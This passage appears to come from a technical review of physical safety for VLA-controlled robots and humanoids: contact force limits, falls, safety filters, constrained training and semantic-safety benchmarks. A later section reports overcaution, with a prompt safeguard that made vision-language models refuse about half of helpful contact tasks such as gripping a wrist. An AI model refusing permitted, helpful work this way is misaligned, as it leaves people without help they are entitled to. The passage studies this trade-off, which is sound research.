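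The limits cover contact with the robot's tool and workpiece as well as its arm, as DGUV notes in its guidance on collaborative robots. A factory installer knows the tool and workpiece in advance, but a robot controlled by a VLA picks up whatever the instruction calls for. Limits set for an empty gripper may not protect people from the object it is holding.

A knife concentrates force on a tiny area. In the Mainz study, the median pain threshold on the finger pad corresponded to a peak pressure of 185 newtons per square centimetre. A one-square-millimetre knife tip produces that pressure with less than 2 N. To stay below that force, the 10 kg robot in the spring model would have to approach a hand at about one centimetre per second. Even that is too fast, because the study used a blunt-edged probe, which can't cut skin. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative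 specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a weak, force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. Normally it isn't, unless something else keeps people away from the blade.

A hot pan can burn someone at almost no force, and a force sensor can't measure its temperature.

Carrying a heavy object lowers a robot's speed limit. If the 10 kg robot picks up a 23 kg crate, the most that Digit 5 can lift, its effective mass rises to 33 kg and its speed limit for contact with a person's chest falls from 0.63 to 0.42 metres per second. A robot can weigh the crate with its joint sensors as it lifts and slow down accordingly. If the crate has a hard corner, the pressure limit may require an even lower speed.

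Since 2025, ISO 10218-2 has treated only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. With a VLA, the application can change with every instruction. One remedy is to give the robot a short list of objects it may carry near people, each with its own speed limit, and have it keep its distance while holding anything else. But if the vision model mistakes a bread knife for a wooden spoon, the robot can carry the knife near people at the speed allowed for the spoon. Storing knives out of the robot's reach avoids that error but also rules out some of the cooking people may want a home robot to do.

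### People the limits leave out

Both pain studies tested only healthy adults of working age, so neither included children or people past retirement age. DGUV cautions that the Mainz results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". Age had little effect on pain within the Mainz group, but that doesn't show how an 85-year-old's body responds. Limits based on pain assume that pain comes well before injury, and the gap between the two may be much smaller in someone with brittle bones or thin skin. The limits also don't cover falls caused by a robot's push, which could be worse for a frail person than the blow itself.

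Entering a child's body mass in the formula gives a misleading answer. If only the chest mass changes, from 40 kg to 15, the walking humanoid's speed limit rises from 0.36 to 0.51 metres per second. The limit rises because a lighter body recoils more easily, but the calculation still uses the 280 N force limit for an adult. A valid calculation would need pain or injury limits for children, and it would be unethical to measure these by hitting children with a pendulum.

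Researchers have used dummies instead. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes an earlier study in which researchers drove a 200 kg mobile robot into a child dummy fixed to a wall, at 2 and 6 kilometres per hour. They assessed head and neck injuries, which are much more serious than the onset of pain, using criteria like those used in car-crash research. Even the slower speed, 0.56 metres per second, is about nine times the limit the formula would give that robot for an adult's trapped chest.

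The head and neck are poorly covered even in adults. Fraunhofer's doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow could affect nearby nerves and make the person lose consciousness, so the proposed limit there is an estimate. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a newer draft standard on contact with machines of all kinds, covers the body only up to the shoulders. A robot arm working at the height of a kitchen counter may be level with a small child's face, and even the adult face limit restricts the 10 kg robot to 0.14 metres per second.

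### When a humanoid falls on someone

The spring model describes a robot that moves at a known speed and can be slowed down, but a falling humanoid keeps accelerating, and its controller may be unable to stop it.

If a stiff 60 kg humanoid 1.7 metres tall tips over like a uniform pole, its head is moving at about 2.6 metres per second by the time it has tilted 30 degrees. The effective mass at the end of such a pole is a third of its total mass, or 20 kg here, for which the chest limit is 0.48 metres per second. Someone standing beside the robot would be hit at more than five times the permitted speed. The head would reach about 7 metres per second at floor level. For a person lying there, the model predicts a force of 5,000 N and a chest compressed by 20 centimetres, roughly its entire depth. The exact figure means little because real tissue doesn't behave like a simple spring at such loads,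 but the fall is clearly far outside what the limits were meant to allow.

Falls are a practical concern. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common was a fall onto a person, with 18 events, ahead of a blow from the arm or torso, with 15. These counts describe only the recorded events and don't give a rate of falls or injuries per hour of work.

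Measurements of falling humanoids mostly concern damage to the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested a humanoid called PM01 in falls caused by slips, trips and power loss, with and without soft protectors. The protectors lowered the median impact pressure from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. The lower figure is 1,130 newtons per square centimetre, about six times the median pain threshold on a finger pad. But the robot was hitting the ground, and a human body would give way and spread the load more.

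*SafeFall* (2025) trained a controller to reduce damage to the robot when it falls. Across more than 5,000 falls, it reduced the peak force between robot and ground by 68.3% compared with a controller that kept trying to walk. If the same reduction applied to the person on the floor, 5,000 N would become about 1,600 N, still far above the limit. The robot usually pulls in its legs to lower its hips, which should also help bystanders. But it throws out an arm to absorb energy and protect its head, and that arm could hit someone otherwise out of reach. A controller trained to protect people would need a penalty for hitting them with the arm.

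### Limiting the contact force of a VLA

A VLA that outputs only positions doesn't control how hard the robot presses. If the model places a surface two centimetres too far away, a stiff arm will keep pushing to get there. Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, let the VLA choose the target and propose how the arm should respond to contact, while a separate fast program decides what the arm actually does. The arm behaves like a mass on a damped spring:

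M·dv/dt + D·v + K·x = F

Here F is the measured contact force, x and v are the arm's displacement and speed relative to its target, and M, D and K set how heavy, damped and stiff the arm feels. The VLA proposes these three values. A program called a shield then checks them 250 times a second:

1. It brings each value into a fixed range.
2. If M is about to rise quickly, it adds damping or reduces the rise.
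3. It charges any increase in M or K to an energy budget, which damping refills, and scales the change down if the budget is too low.
4. A force monitor slows the arm to 40% of its speed when the sideways force reaches 15 N, and stops it at 25 N.

If the VLA's proposal is more than 0.3 seconds old, the shield ignores it and makes the arm softer.

PaCo-VLA inserted a connector with a real arm in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 of 30 for a controller with an energy budget but no VLA. No trial reached the force thresholds. PaCo-VLA also plugged in a car-charging connector in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 of 30 for π0.5. In 144 simulated trials, π0.5 stayed within the force limits 87.5% of the time on its own and 95.8% with a safety check on its commands, while PaCo-VLA always did. In another set of 192 simulated trials, however, PaCo-VLA exceeded a limit in about nine.

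These results are good evidence that a separate program can make a VLA gentler with objects. They are weaker evidence about people, who took no part in the tests. The stopping threshold of 25 N is well below even the face limit, but the monitor reacts only after the force reaches 25 N. In the earlier example, a blow to a hand peaks in about 4 milliseconds, which is one cycle of the shield. Builders also usually mount the force sensor at the wrist, where it can't detect the robot's elbow hitting somebody.

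The shield's mathematical guarantee covers passivity, which roughly means the controller can't keep adding energy to a contact. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't limit the peak force, and Zanella and colleagues call it a common misconception that a passive robot is safe. PaCo-VLA's energy budget starts at 10 joules, while in the spring model a chest reaches its impact limit at about 1.6 joules and a face at 0.03.

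To protect a person the VLA never noticed, the robot therefore also needs a speed cap that applies before contact. A lower-level controller that the VLA can't override has to enforce the cap, and the cap has to account for the mass of the robot and its load.

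## Can a safety filter keep a learned policy away from people?

A speed cap makes a collision less severe but doesn't prevent it. To prevent collisions, builders can add a safety filter, which is software that checks each movement a policy proposes and changes it if it would break a safety condition. The shield in PaCo-VLA uses a condition on contact force. Other filters use a condition on distance, and most of those enforce it with a method called a control barrier function.

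Filters suit VLAs because a builder can add one to a finished policy without retraining it. A filter also checks each command just before the robot carries it out, so it can change a movement partway through an action chunk, using sensor data newer than the image the chunk came from.

### How a control barrier function works

The builder chooses a function h that is positive while the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For keeping a distance, the simplest choice is h = d − d_min, where d is the gap between robot and person and d_min is the smallest gap the builder accepts. Every command must then satisfy

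dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The constant α, measured per second, sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The permitted approach speed shrinks with h and reaches zero at h = 0. Even if the robot always approaches as fast as the rule allows, h decays as h(0)e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

Many commands usually satisfy the rule. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal, u_policy:

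minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the proposal already satisfies the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose a robot's hand is 0.5 metres from a person standing still, the minimum gap is 0.3 metres and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.2 metres, and it may fall by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second. If the policy outputs a velocity of 0.8 metres per second towards the person, the filter reduces it to 0.4. If the output also includes sideways movement, the filter does not change that part, so the hand curves around the person.

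If the person walks in at 1.6 metres per second, the gap shrinks at four times the rate the rule allows, even if the robot stands still. To follow the rule, the robot has to back away at 1.2 metres per second. It may be unable to because the arm can't reverse that quickly or there is a counter behind it. If the robot only stops, the person uses up the 0.2-metre margin in an eighth of a second and reaches the robot in about a third of a second.

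| Gap | Person standing still | Person walking in at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Approach at up to 2.4 m/s | Approach at up to 0.8 m/s |
| 1.1 m | Approach at up to 1.6 m/s | Stand still |
| 0.7 m | Approach at up to 0.8 m/s | Back away at 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | Approach at up to 0.4 m/s | Back away at 1.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | Come no closer | Back away at 1.6 m/s |

With these settings, the robot has to start retreating when a walking person is 1.1 metres away. The arm in the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring had to stop at a similar distance, 1.19 metres, but didn't have to retreat.

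A larger α lets the robot work closer to people but requires harder braking. A robot that follows the limit towards a stationary person decelerates at α times its current speed. At 0.8 metres per second, that is 1.6 metres per second squared if α is 2, and 8 if α is 10. Several of the filters below use an α of 10. A light arm may be able to brake that hard, but a loaded mobile robot probably can't.

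### AEGIS and its benchmark

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, a filter from December 2025 that they present as the first to put a control barrier function around a VLA. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way.
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and two depth cameras supply points on its surface.
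3. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely noise, and fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the main cluster of those that remain.
4. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The filter uses the distance between the two ellipsoids as h and checks each command, 20 times a second.

The calculation in the last step takes about a third of a millisecond, so the filter hardly slows the robot. The earlier steps are poorly suited to protecting people. If the model identifies a milk carton, the filter does not protect someone leaning over the table, and even if it identifies the person, the discarded points could include an outstretched hand.

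To test AEGIS, the team built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 16 tabletop tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle close to the target object and another with an obstacle further away, in the robot's path. The team ran each of the 32 scenarios 50 times, for 1,600 episodes. The obstacles are moka pots, storage boxes, milk cartons, wine bottles, mugs and books. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves.

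With AEGIS, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 77.85% of episodes, up from 18.69% without it. It also completed 68.13% of tasks, up from 50.88%, partly because the obstacles it knocked over without AEGIS often landed on the object it was supposed to pick up. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in choosing, locating or measuring the obstacle, and to parts of the arm that the gripper's ellipsoid doesn't cover.

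The benchmark's safety score covers only the designated obstacle, so a robot can pass the carton safely, knock over a mug and still get a perfect score. *WBAG* (2026) applies a stricter rule to the same scenes, counting an episode as unsafe if any object the robot has no need to touch moves more than a centimetre.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start of the task, because the vision-language model is too slow to run continuously. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the slow model by using information already inside the policy. A VLA contains many attention heads, parts of the network that give each patch of the image a weight. The team compared the heads of π0.5 over four episodes and found one that reliably puts its weight on the object the robot is about to reach for.

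Their filter, KNOWS, reads that head in 0.8 milliseconds. It adds up the weights on each object over recent frames. If one object's total is clearly the highest, the filter exempts that object, since the robot has to touch it, and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats all tracked objects as obstacles.

The team added a level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. For comparison, they tested a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position and never updated it, as a stand-in for systems like AEGIS. These collision rates are averages over the benchmark's four task groups, calculated from the paper's results.

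| Filter | Static obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

Locating the obstacle once is slightly better while nothing moves and nearly useless when something does.

KNOWS treats everything but the task object as an obstacle, but only if its detector finds it. The team trained that detector to pick out things a robot can handle, so it may miss people. The software also fits ellipsoids to objects only at the start of a task, so someone who walks in halfway through probably has none. When the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, the tracker leaves the object at its last known position. This is reasonable for a mug, but a person may keep moving while hidden behind the arm.

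KNOWS also protects only the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the AEGIS design with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle as it moves. In simulation, π0.5 disturbed the obstacle in 65.62% of episodes without a filter, 35.74% with AEGIS and 27.27% with the new filter. On a real arm, the robot touched a bottle or box in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 32 times as fast as the moving obstacles in the simulation, which travelled at 5 centimetres per second.

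### Protecting the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, do without a separate shape for each obstacle. Depth sensors fill a three-dimensional grid, and the software marks each cell as occupied or free. It then computes h everywhere in the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

where f is negative and h is zero on every surface. With a constant f, the same equation gives the temperature in a room that is heated evenly throughout while its surfaces stay at zero degrees. The air is warm in the open and cools smoothly towards each surface. The filter applies the barrier rule at hundreds of points spread over the arm and whatever it is carrying.

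A fine grid gives a more accurate h but takes longer to solve. With one-centimetre cells throughout the workspace, each update took 262 milliseconds. The team cut this to 8.5 milliseconds by using three-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and one-centimetre cells only around the task.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The team reran AEGIS under the same conditions and gave it the obstacle's correct name.

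| Filter on π0.5 | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the carried object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, and most of that reduction came from protecting the carried object as well as the arm. It also completed fewer tasks, so a warehouse manager might prefer AEGIS, but collisions matter most for a bystander.

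The team then ran VLPSA on a real Franka arm, with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras monitoring the workspace. The policy had learned from 430 obstacle-free demonstrations to put a banana in a bowl. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the arm's way. The robot completed the task twice, and h stayed positive throughout.

This shows that the whole system can run fast enough on real hardware, but a single trial can't give a collision rate. The positive h is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the software computes h from the same map that the filter uses. If the sensors miss a hand, h stays high. The system also clears the map inside a detector's box around the banana so that the gripper can reach it. If someone else reaches for the banana, the system may clear their hand from the map too.

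### Steering away or braking

A control barrier function can push the robot off the path the policy chose. The policy then receives camera images unlike any in its demonstrations and may not recover. Hu and colleagues saw robots avoid the obstacle and then fail the task for this reason.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative with real people. Their filter, PACS, keeps the arm on the policy's path and changes only its speed. Up to a thousand times a second, it calculates whether the person and the arm could reach the same space before the arm stops. If they could, the arm makes a stopping motion that the software has already checked. For tasks that need contact, PACS lets the arm keep moving as long as its energy stays below a limit for the body part it might hit.

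In one task, a Franka arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. The arm succeeded in 80% of runs with the PACS safety filter and 43% with a control barrier function. In another task, the arm took blocks from a person's moving hand. Controlled by a small VLA called SmolVLA, it succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 77% without it, so PACS reduced task success little or not at all.

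The team recorded no violations of the safety limits with PACS, compared with an average of 56% of the time without it. A violation means that the arm could have hit the person while moving too fast, and most violations involved no contact. The team ran each test 30 times, and three of the tests involved a real person. Ninety runs without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In a feeding test, the counted runs used a printed face, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

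Braking works well for people because they usually move on, but a robot that can only brake would wait indefinitely in front of a carton in its way. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. A builder could combine the two methods, steering around objects and braking for people, but the robot would then have to tell people from objects.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that a gripper protected by AEGIS cannot hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has chosen the right obstacle and that the two ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Agarwal adds that such proofs also assume a stationary hazard, exact measurements, a safe starting position and a robot that can always carry out a safe command. Park and colleagues claim less for KNOWS, calling its barrier "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate".

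The most important assumption for people's safety is that the sensors have detected them. In the worked example, the filter slowed the robot because it had a value for the gap. If the person is out of view or the software misses them, the filter can't calculate h or apply its rule to them, so it passes on the proposed 0.8 metres per second unchanged. The proof still holds for every obstacle the system did detect, and the log may show a positive h until the robot hits the person.

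*CSF* (2026) tested a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid that was about to punch or kick an object. When a person came into view, the filter switched on a rule protecting people and the robot stopped the strike. If the camera had missed the person, the rule would have stayed off.

A filter can protect unseen people if, like OcclusionCBF, it treats unseen space as possibly occupied. VLPSA marks a cell as occupied only after sensor readings raise its probability of being occupied above a threshold, so it probably treats unseen space as free. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't protect against obstacles the sensors never detect.

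Even when the filter detects a person, it can let the robot move too fast if it has their position or speed wrong. If the sensors report a gap of 0.7 metres when it is really 0.5, the filter in the example allows the full 0.8 metres per second. If the software treats a walking person as standing still, it lets the robot move towards them at 0.4 metres per second. Agarwal measured the effect of such errors by moving an obstacle after the software had fixed its position. The filter kept 82% of its benefit after a shift of 2.5 centimetres, but only 28% after 5 centimetres, a distance a walking person covers almost at once.

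A filter also depends on the robot having a command that satisfies every rule, and there may be none when a person is on one side and a wall on the other. In that case, KNOWS stops the arm. Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command and records that it did so, which removes the protection when the robot has the least room to move. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a mathematical guarantee.

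### Evidence about people

Most of these results concern cartons and mugs. Cui and colleagues' benchmark comparison marks SafeLIBERO as including no close interaction between people and robots. Some studies also leave out sensing. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a camera-based filter on a robot driving past a moving human figure. This test is closer to the real problem, although the figure is simulated and the two filters used for comparison received its true position.

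*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison involving any part of the human body, using the simulated hands from Cui and colleagues' benchmark. The paper's own filter predicts the gripper's path over the next five commands and blocks any command that would bring it within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. The system treats any surface it can't assign to the robot or the task as an obstacle, so it doesn't have to recognise a hand. The table gives the share of 450 episodes with at least one safety violation, averaged over three difficulty levels.

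| Policy | No filter | Adapted AEGIS | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 74% | 52% | 28% |
| π0.5 trained on collision-free demonstrations | 54% | 37% | 4% |

The 4% is encouraging, but the robot completed the task without a violation in only 23% of those episodes, the same as without a filter. The absolute rates are also uncertain. On the hardest hand tasks, Cui and colleagues reported collisions in 10% of runs for their safety-trained π0.5, while CarryOn's tests of the released version found violations in 81%. The two papers may count different events, so comparisons between filters within one study are more reliable than the absolute rates.

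CarryOn's perception step takes about 171 milliseconds. In that time a person can walk 27 centimetres, four times the distance at which the filter intervenes. A low violation rate with simulated hands is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform when someone walks up to the robot.

VLPSA's 91.2% avoidance rate means a collision in about one episode in eleven. SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle in the way every time and counts light touches, so this isn't an injury rate. But if a home robot had to avoid someone 100 times a day, it would touch someone about nine times a day at this rate. To touch someone at most once a year, it would have to succeed 99.997% of the time, which means failing about 3,200 times less often. A benchmark of 1,600 episodes is too small to demonstrate that, because even a run with no collisions would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate was below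 about 1 in 530.

A filter with these results can still save a lot of glasses and may reduce how often the robot needs a protective stop. The stop should have its own sensors, though, so that it can protect a person the filter's camera misses.

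## Can a policy be trained to be careful around people?

A safety filter corrects movements after the policy proposes them. Training can change what the policy proposes, so that the robot keeps its distance from a bystander before any filter has to act. The behaviour cloning loss has no term for people, but developers can add a safety term in a further round of training.

### What a success score leaves out

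Developers usually compare policies by how often they complete a task. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published navigation policies, two of them VLAs, on 1,839 simulated indoor routes to find out how many collisions that score leaves out. The robot follows a written instruction and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. The usual scoring does not penalise it for bumping into walls and furniture on the way.

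Depending on the policy, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included a collision.

| Policy | Success | Success without a collision | Success if obstacles stop the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav (VLA) | 67.5% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN (VLA) | 56.0% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

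OmniNav has the highest success rate but ranks fourth when runs with collisions don't count. In the simulator, a robot that hits a wall normally slides along it and carries on. The last column shows the effect of switching sliding off, which lowered success by 12 to 36 percentage points. Some software detects collisions by checking whether the robot failed to move. With sliding on, that check classed 78% to 88% of the runs with contact as collision-free.

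The benchmark counts a collision when an obstacle cuts a forward step short. It records no force and includes no moving people, so its collision rates don't predict how often these policies would hit someone. They do show that a developer who picks the policy with the best success score may get one that collides more often.

The policies' confidence scores predicted collisions poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.30 and 0.67, while a simple calculation from depth images scored 0.76 to 0.83 on the same routes.

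### Training under a cost limit

One remedy is to subtract points for every unsafe act during training. The developer then has to guess the right penalty. If it is too small, the policy accepts collisions as the price of finishing sooner, and if it is too large, the policy may hardly move. In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on unsafe acts and the algorithm adjusts the penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to a VLA. The aim is to

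maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ b

where J_R is the expected reward for the task, J_C is the expected total cost of unsafe acts in a run, and b is the limit. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It adjusts the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C, where λ is the current penalty, and then updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − b))

The constant η sets the size of the update. The penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit. Once the policy is below it, the penalty shrinks and the task reward counts for more.

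Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a policy trained on demonstrations, and trained it further in simulated homes. It had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Each violation of a safety rule cost one point. There were five kinds:

- colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- knocking over fragile things near the target
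- toppling a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy only for success, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run in homes not used in training.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
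|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The paper's headline result is that SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. SafeVLA's success rate was also about three percentage points higher on average. However, halving the cost limit on the first task, from 2.32 to 1.16, lowered its success rate from 86% to 82%.

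None of the five costs involved a person. A cost for coming too close to someone could be added, but the simulator would then need people who move realistically and sometimes behave unexpectedly. The training scenes also matter a great deal. When the team trained the policy in simple one-room homes without the hazardous arrangements, its cost on the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. A policy that never meets people in training is therefore unlikely to learn to be careful around them from a penalty for breaking objects.

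All of this took place in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues write that real robots will still need external protection such as barriers or filters.

Newer methods try to anticipate violations. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model to predict the future safety costs of an action. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. The policy pursues its task while a violation is avoidable, and otherwise learns to get back to safety. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 points. The second network learns from safety scores that a vision-language model gives to images. That could be a weakness near people, since the models tested on TouchSafeBench often failed to recognise that a robot was touching someone.

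### Acting on what the model already detects

A policy may have information about a person and not use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on What You See*, found this in OmniVLA, a VLA for navigation. They took pavement scenes recorded by a robot, digitally replaced the pedestrians with objects such as bins and traffic cones, and compared the paths OmniVLA planned. It left just 0.2 centimetres more room for a person than for an object in the same place. Its detours depended on contrast, and were wider when the same pedestrian stood out more from the background. Yet a simple classifier could use the network's internal values to distinguish people from objects, and to predict an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy.

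Their training method, SALSA, has two stages. The first uses 26,663 pairs of scenes, one with a person and one with an object in the person's place. It adds the penalty

max(0, 0.15 − (c_person − c_object))

where c is the clearance in metres that the planned path leaves. The penalty reaches zero when the person gets 15 centimetres more room than the object. The second stage looks about one second ahead in the recording. If the robot was about to come within 30 centimetres of anything, the policy learns to steer away at 30% of its speed, and if within 15 centimetres, to stop.

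| Measure | Original OmniVLA | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions (under 60 cm) in 4,902 frames | 2,460 | 2,580 | 334 |
| Average clearance from obstacles | 0.79 m | 0.68 m | 1.38 m |
| Pairs in which the model favoured the person | 53% | 96% | 93% |
| Progress compared with the human driver | 109% | 85% | 97% |

Learning to treat people differently did not by itself make the robot safer. Near-collisions fell only after the second stage, which applies to every obstacle. Even then, the robot gave people only 4.5 centimetres more room than objects, well short of the 15-centimetre target. It also made about 12 points less progress than before, a modest loss given the 86% drop in near-collisions.

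These figures come from comparing planned paths with recorded laser scans, so the robot and the pedestrians could not react to each other. The team also put the policy on a four-legged robot and had a person approach and stop in front of it, five times with each version. The original hit the person or another obstacle once and reached its goal once. The retrained version reached its goal every time without a collision, but five clean runs are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 45%. The paper does not report the robot's speed near people.

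Changing how a model moves may not require retraining all of it. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) froze a 7-billion-parameter VLA and trained just 256 additional numbers to make it carry objects higher. They rewarded height and penalised the policy if its success rate fell below 90%. On the two simulated tasks used for training, the strongest version carried a bowl about 12 to 13 centimetres higher and still succeeded 92% of the time. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the bowl by about two millimetres.

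But average success on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 24%. The success requirement had covered only the two training tasks. Scaling down the learned change recovers much of the loss. A gentler version, trained with a different algorithm, raised the bowl by 6.5 centimetres with 54% success on the other tasks. When scaled to 60% strength, it still raised the bowl by 3.2 centimetres, and success on the other tasks rose to 93%.

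Developers could try the same approach with speed or clearance, which Tcheng and Zhu leave to future work. Their experiments involved no people or real robots. A developer who trained a policy to move slowly near people would also have to check every other task the robot performs, because the damage in the experiments appeared where nobody had set a requirement.

### Dangerous instructions and scenes

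Some dangers have little to do with distance, so a laser scanner can't detect them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses the term semantic safety for common-sense limits that are too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

That paper introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark. The second version (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) draws its scenarios from real injury reports and its physical limits partly from ISO's robot standards. It tests whether a model can assess the risk of injury in a written scenario, stay within the limits of a particular robot body, and detect danger developing in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the physical limits at least 30% of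 the time. The models did better with text than with video. The three named here are more than a year old, and current models may do better.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, dates from July 2026 and tests the reasoning model that directs the VLA. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop when someone is too close or hardware fails, keeping the VLA away from tasks it probably can't do, and asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. These abilities are closer to what a robot near people needs than the ability to answer questions about injuries.

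In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 also follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid for a person, then resumed work by itself once the area was clear. But in the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, and in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company describes the stopping feature in its robot models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

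Recognising a hazard also doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises SafeAgentBench, a test from 2024 in which household agents refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In another test, AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at perceiving hazards almost never refused. And many accidents would begin with a harmless instruction. A model has no reason to refuse "Unload the dishwasher", but a child may crawl under the open door a minute later.

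### When safeguards block useful contact

A robot that refuses all forceful contact with people can't help someone out of a chair. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) measured this trade-off in three vision-language models. The team showed each model an image and asked it to plan the force a robot should apply. Three of the tasks were meant to help, such as setting a dislocated wrist or massaging a neck, and three were violent, such as breaking the wrist or strangling the neck. Half of the 1,800 prompts also included Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human, and told the model to stop if it might break that law.

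In a second test, the models were asked how hard to grip a wrist or neck. The table gives the share of requests for which they supplied a forceful plan or a grip strength.

| Test | Harmful, no safeguard | Harmful, with safeguard | Helpful, no safeguard | Helpful, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a force | 53% | 19% | 50% | 38–39% |
| Choosing a grip | 67% | 1.7% | 91% | 45% |

The safeguard reduced both harmful and helpful contact. In the grip test, it blocked nearly all the harmful grips on average, but also half the helpful ones. Results varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from supplying 73% of the helpful grips to none, while GPT-4.1 Mini still supplied all of them and went from supplying 100% of the harmful ones to at most about 5%. The safeguard therefore does not have to reduce useful contact.

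The study counted a plan as helpful if the task was helpful and the force was large enough, without testing whether the motion would have worked. Some refusals may have been sensible, since one of the helpful tasks was making a surgical incision in the stomach. The safeguard was a paragraph in a prompt, and training might separate helpful contact from harmful contact better or worse than that. But a developer who trains a policy to avoid touching people should measure how much helpful contact is lost as well as how much harm is avoided.

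### Averages and rare accidents

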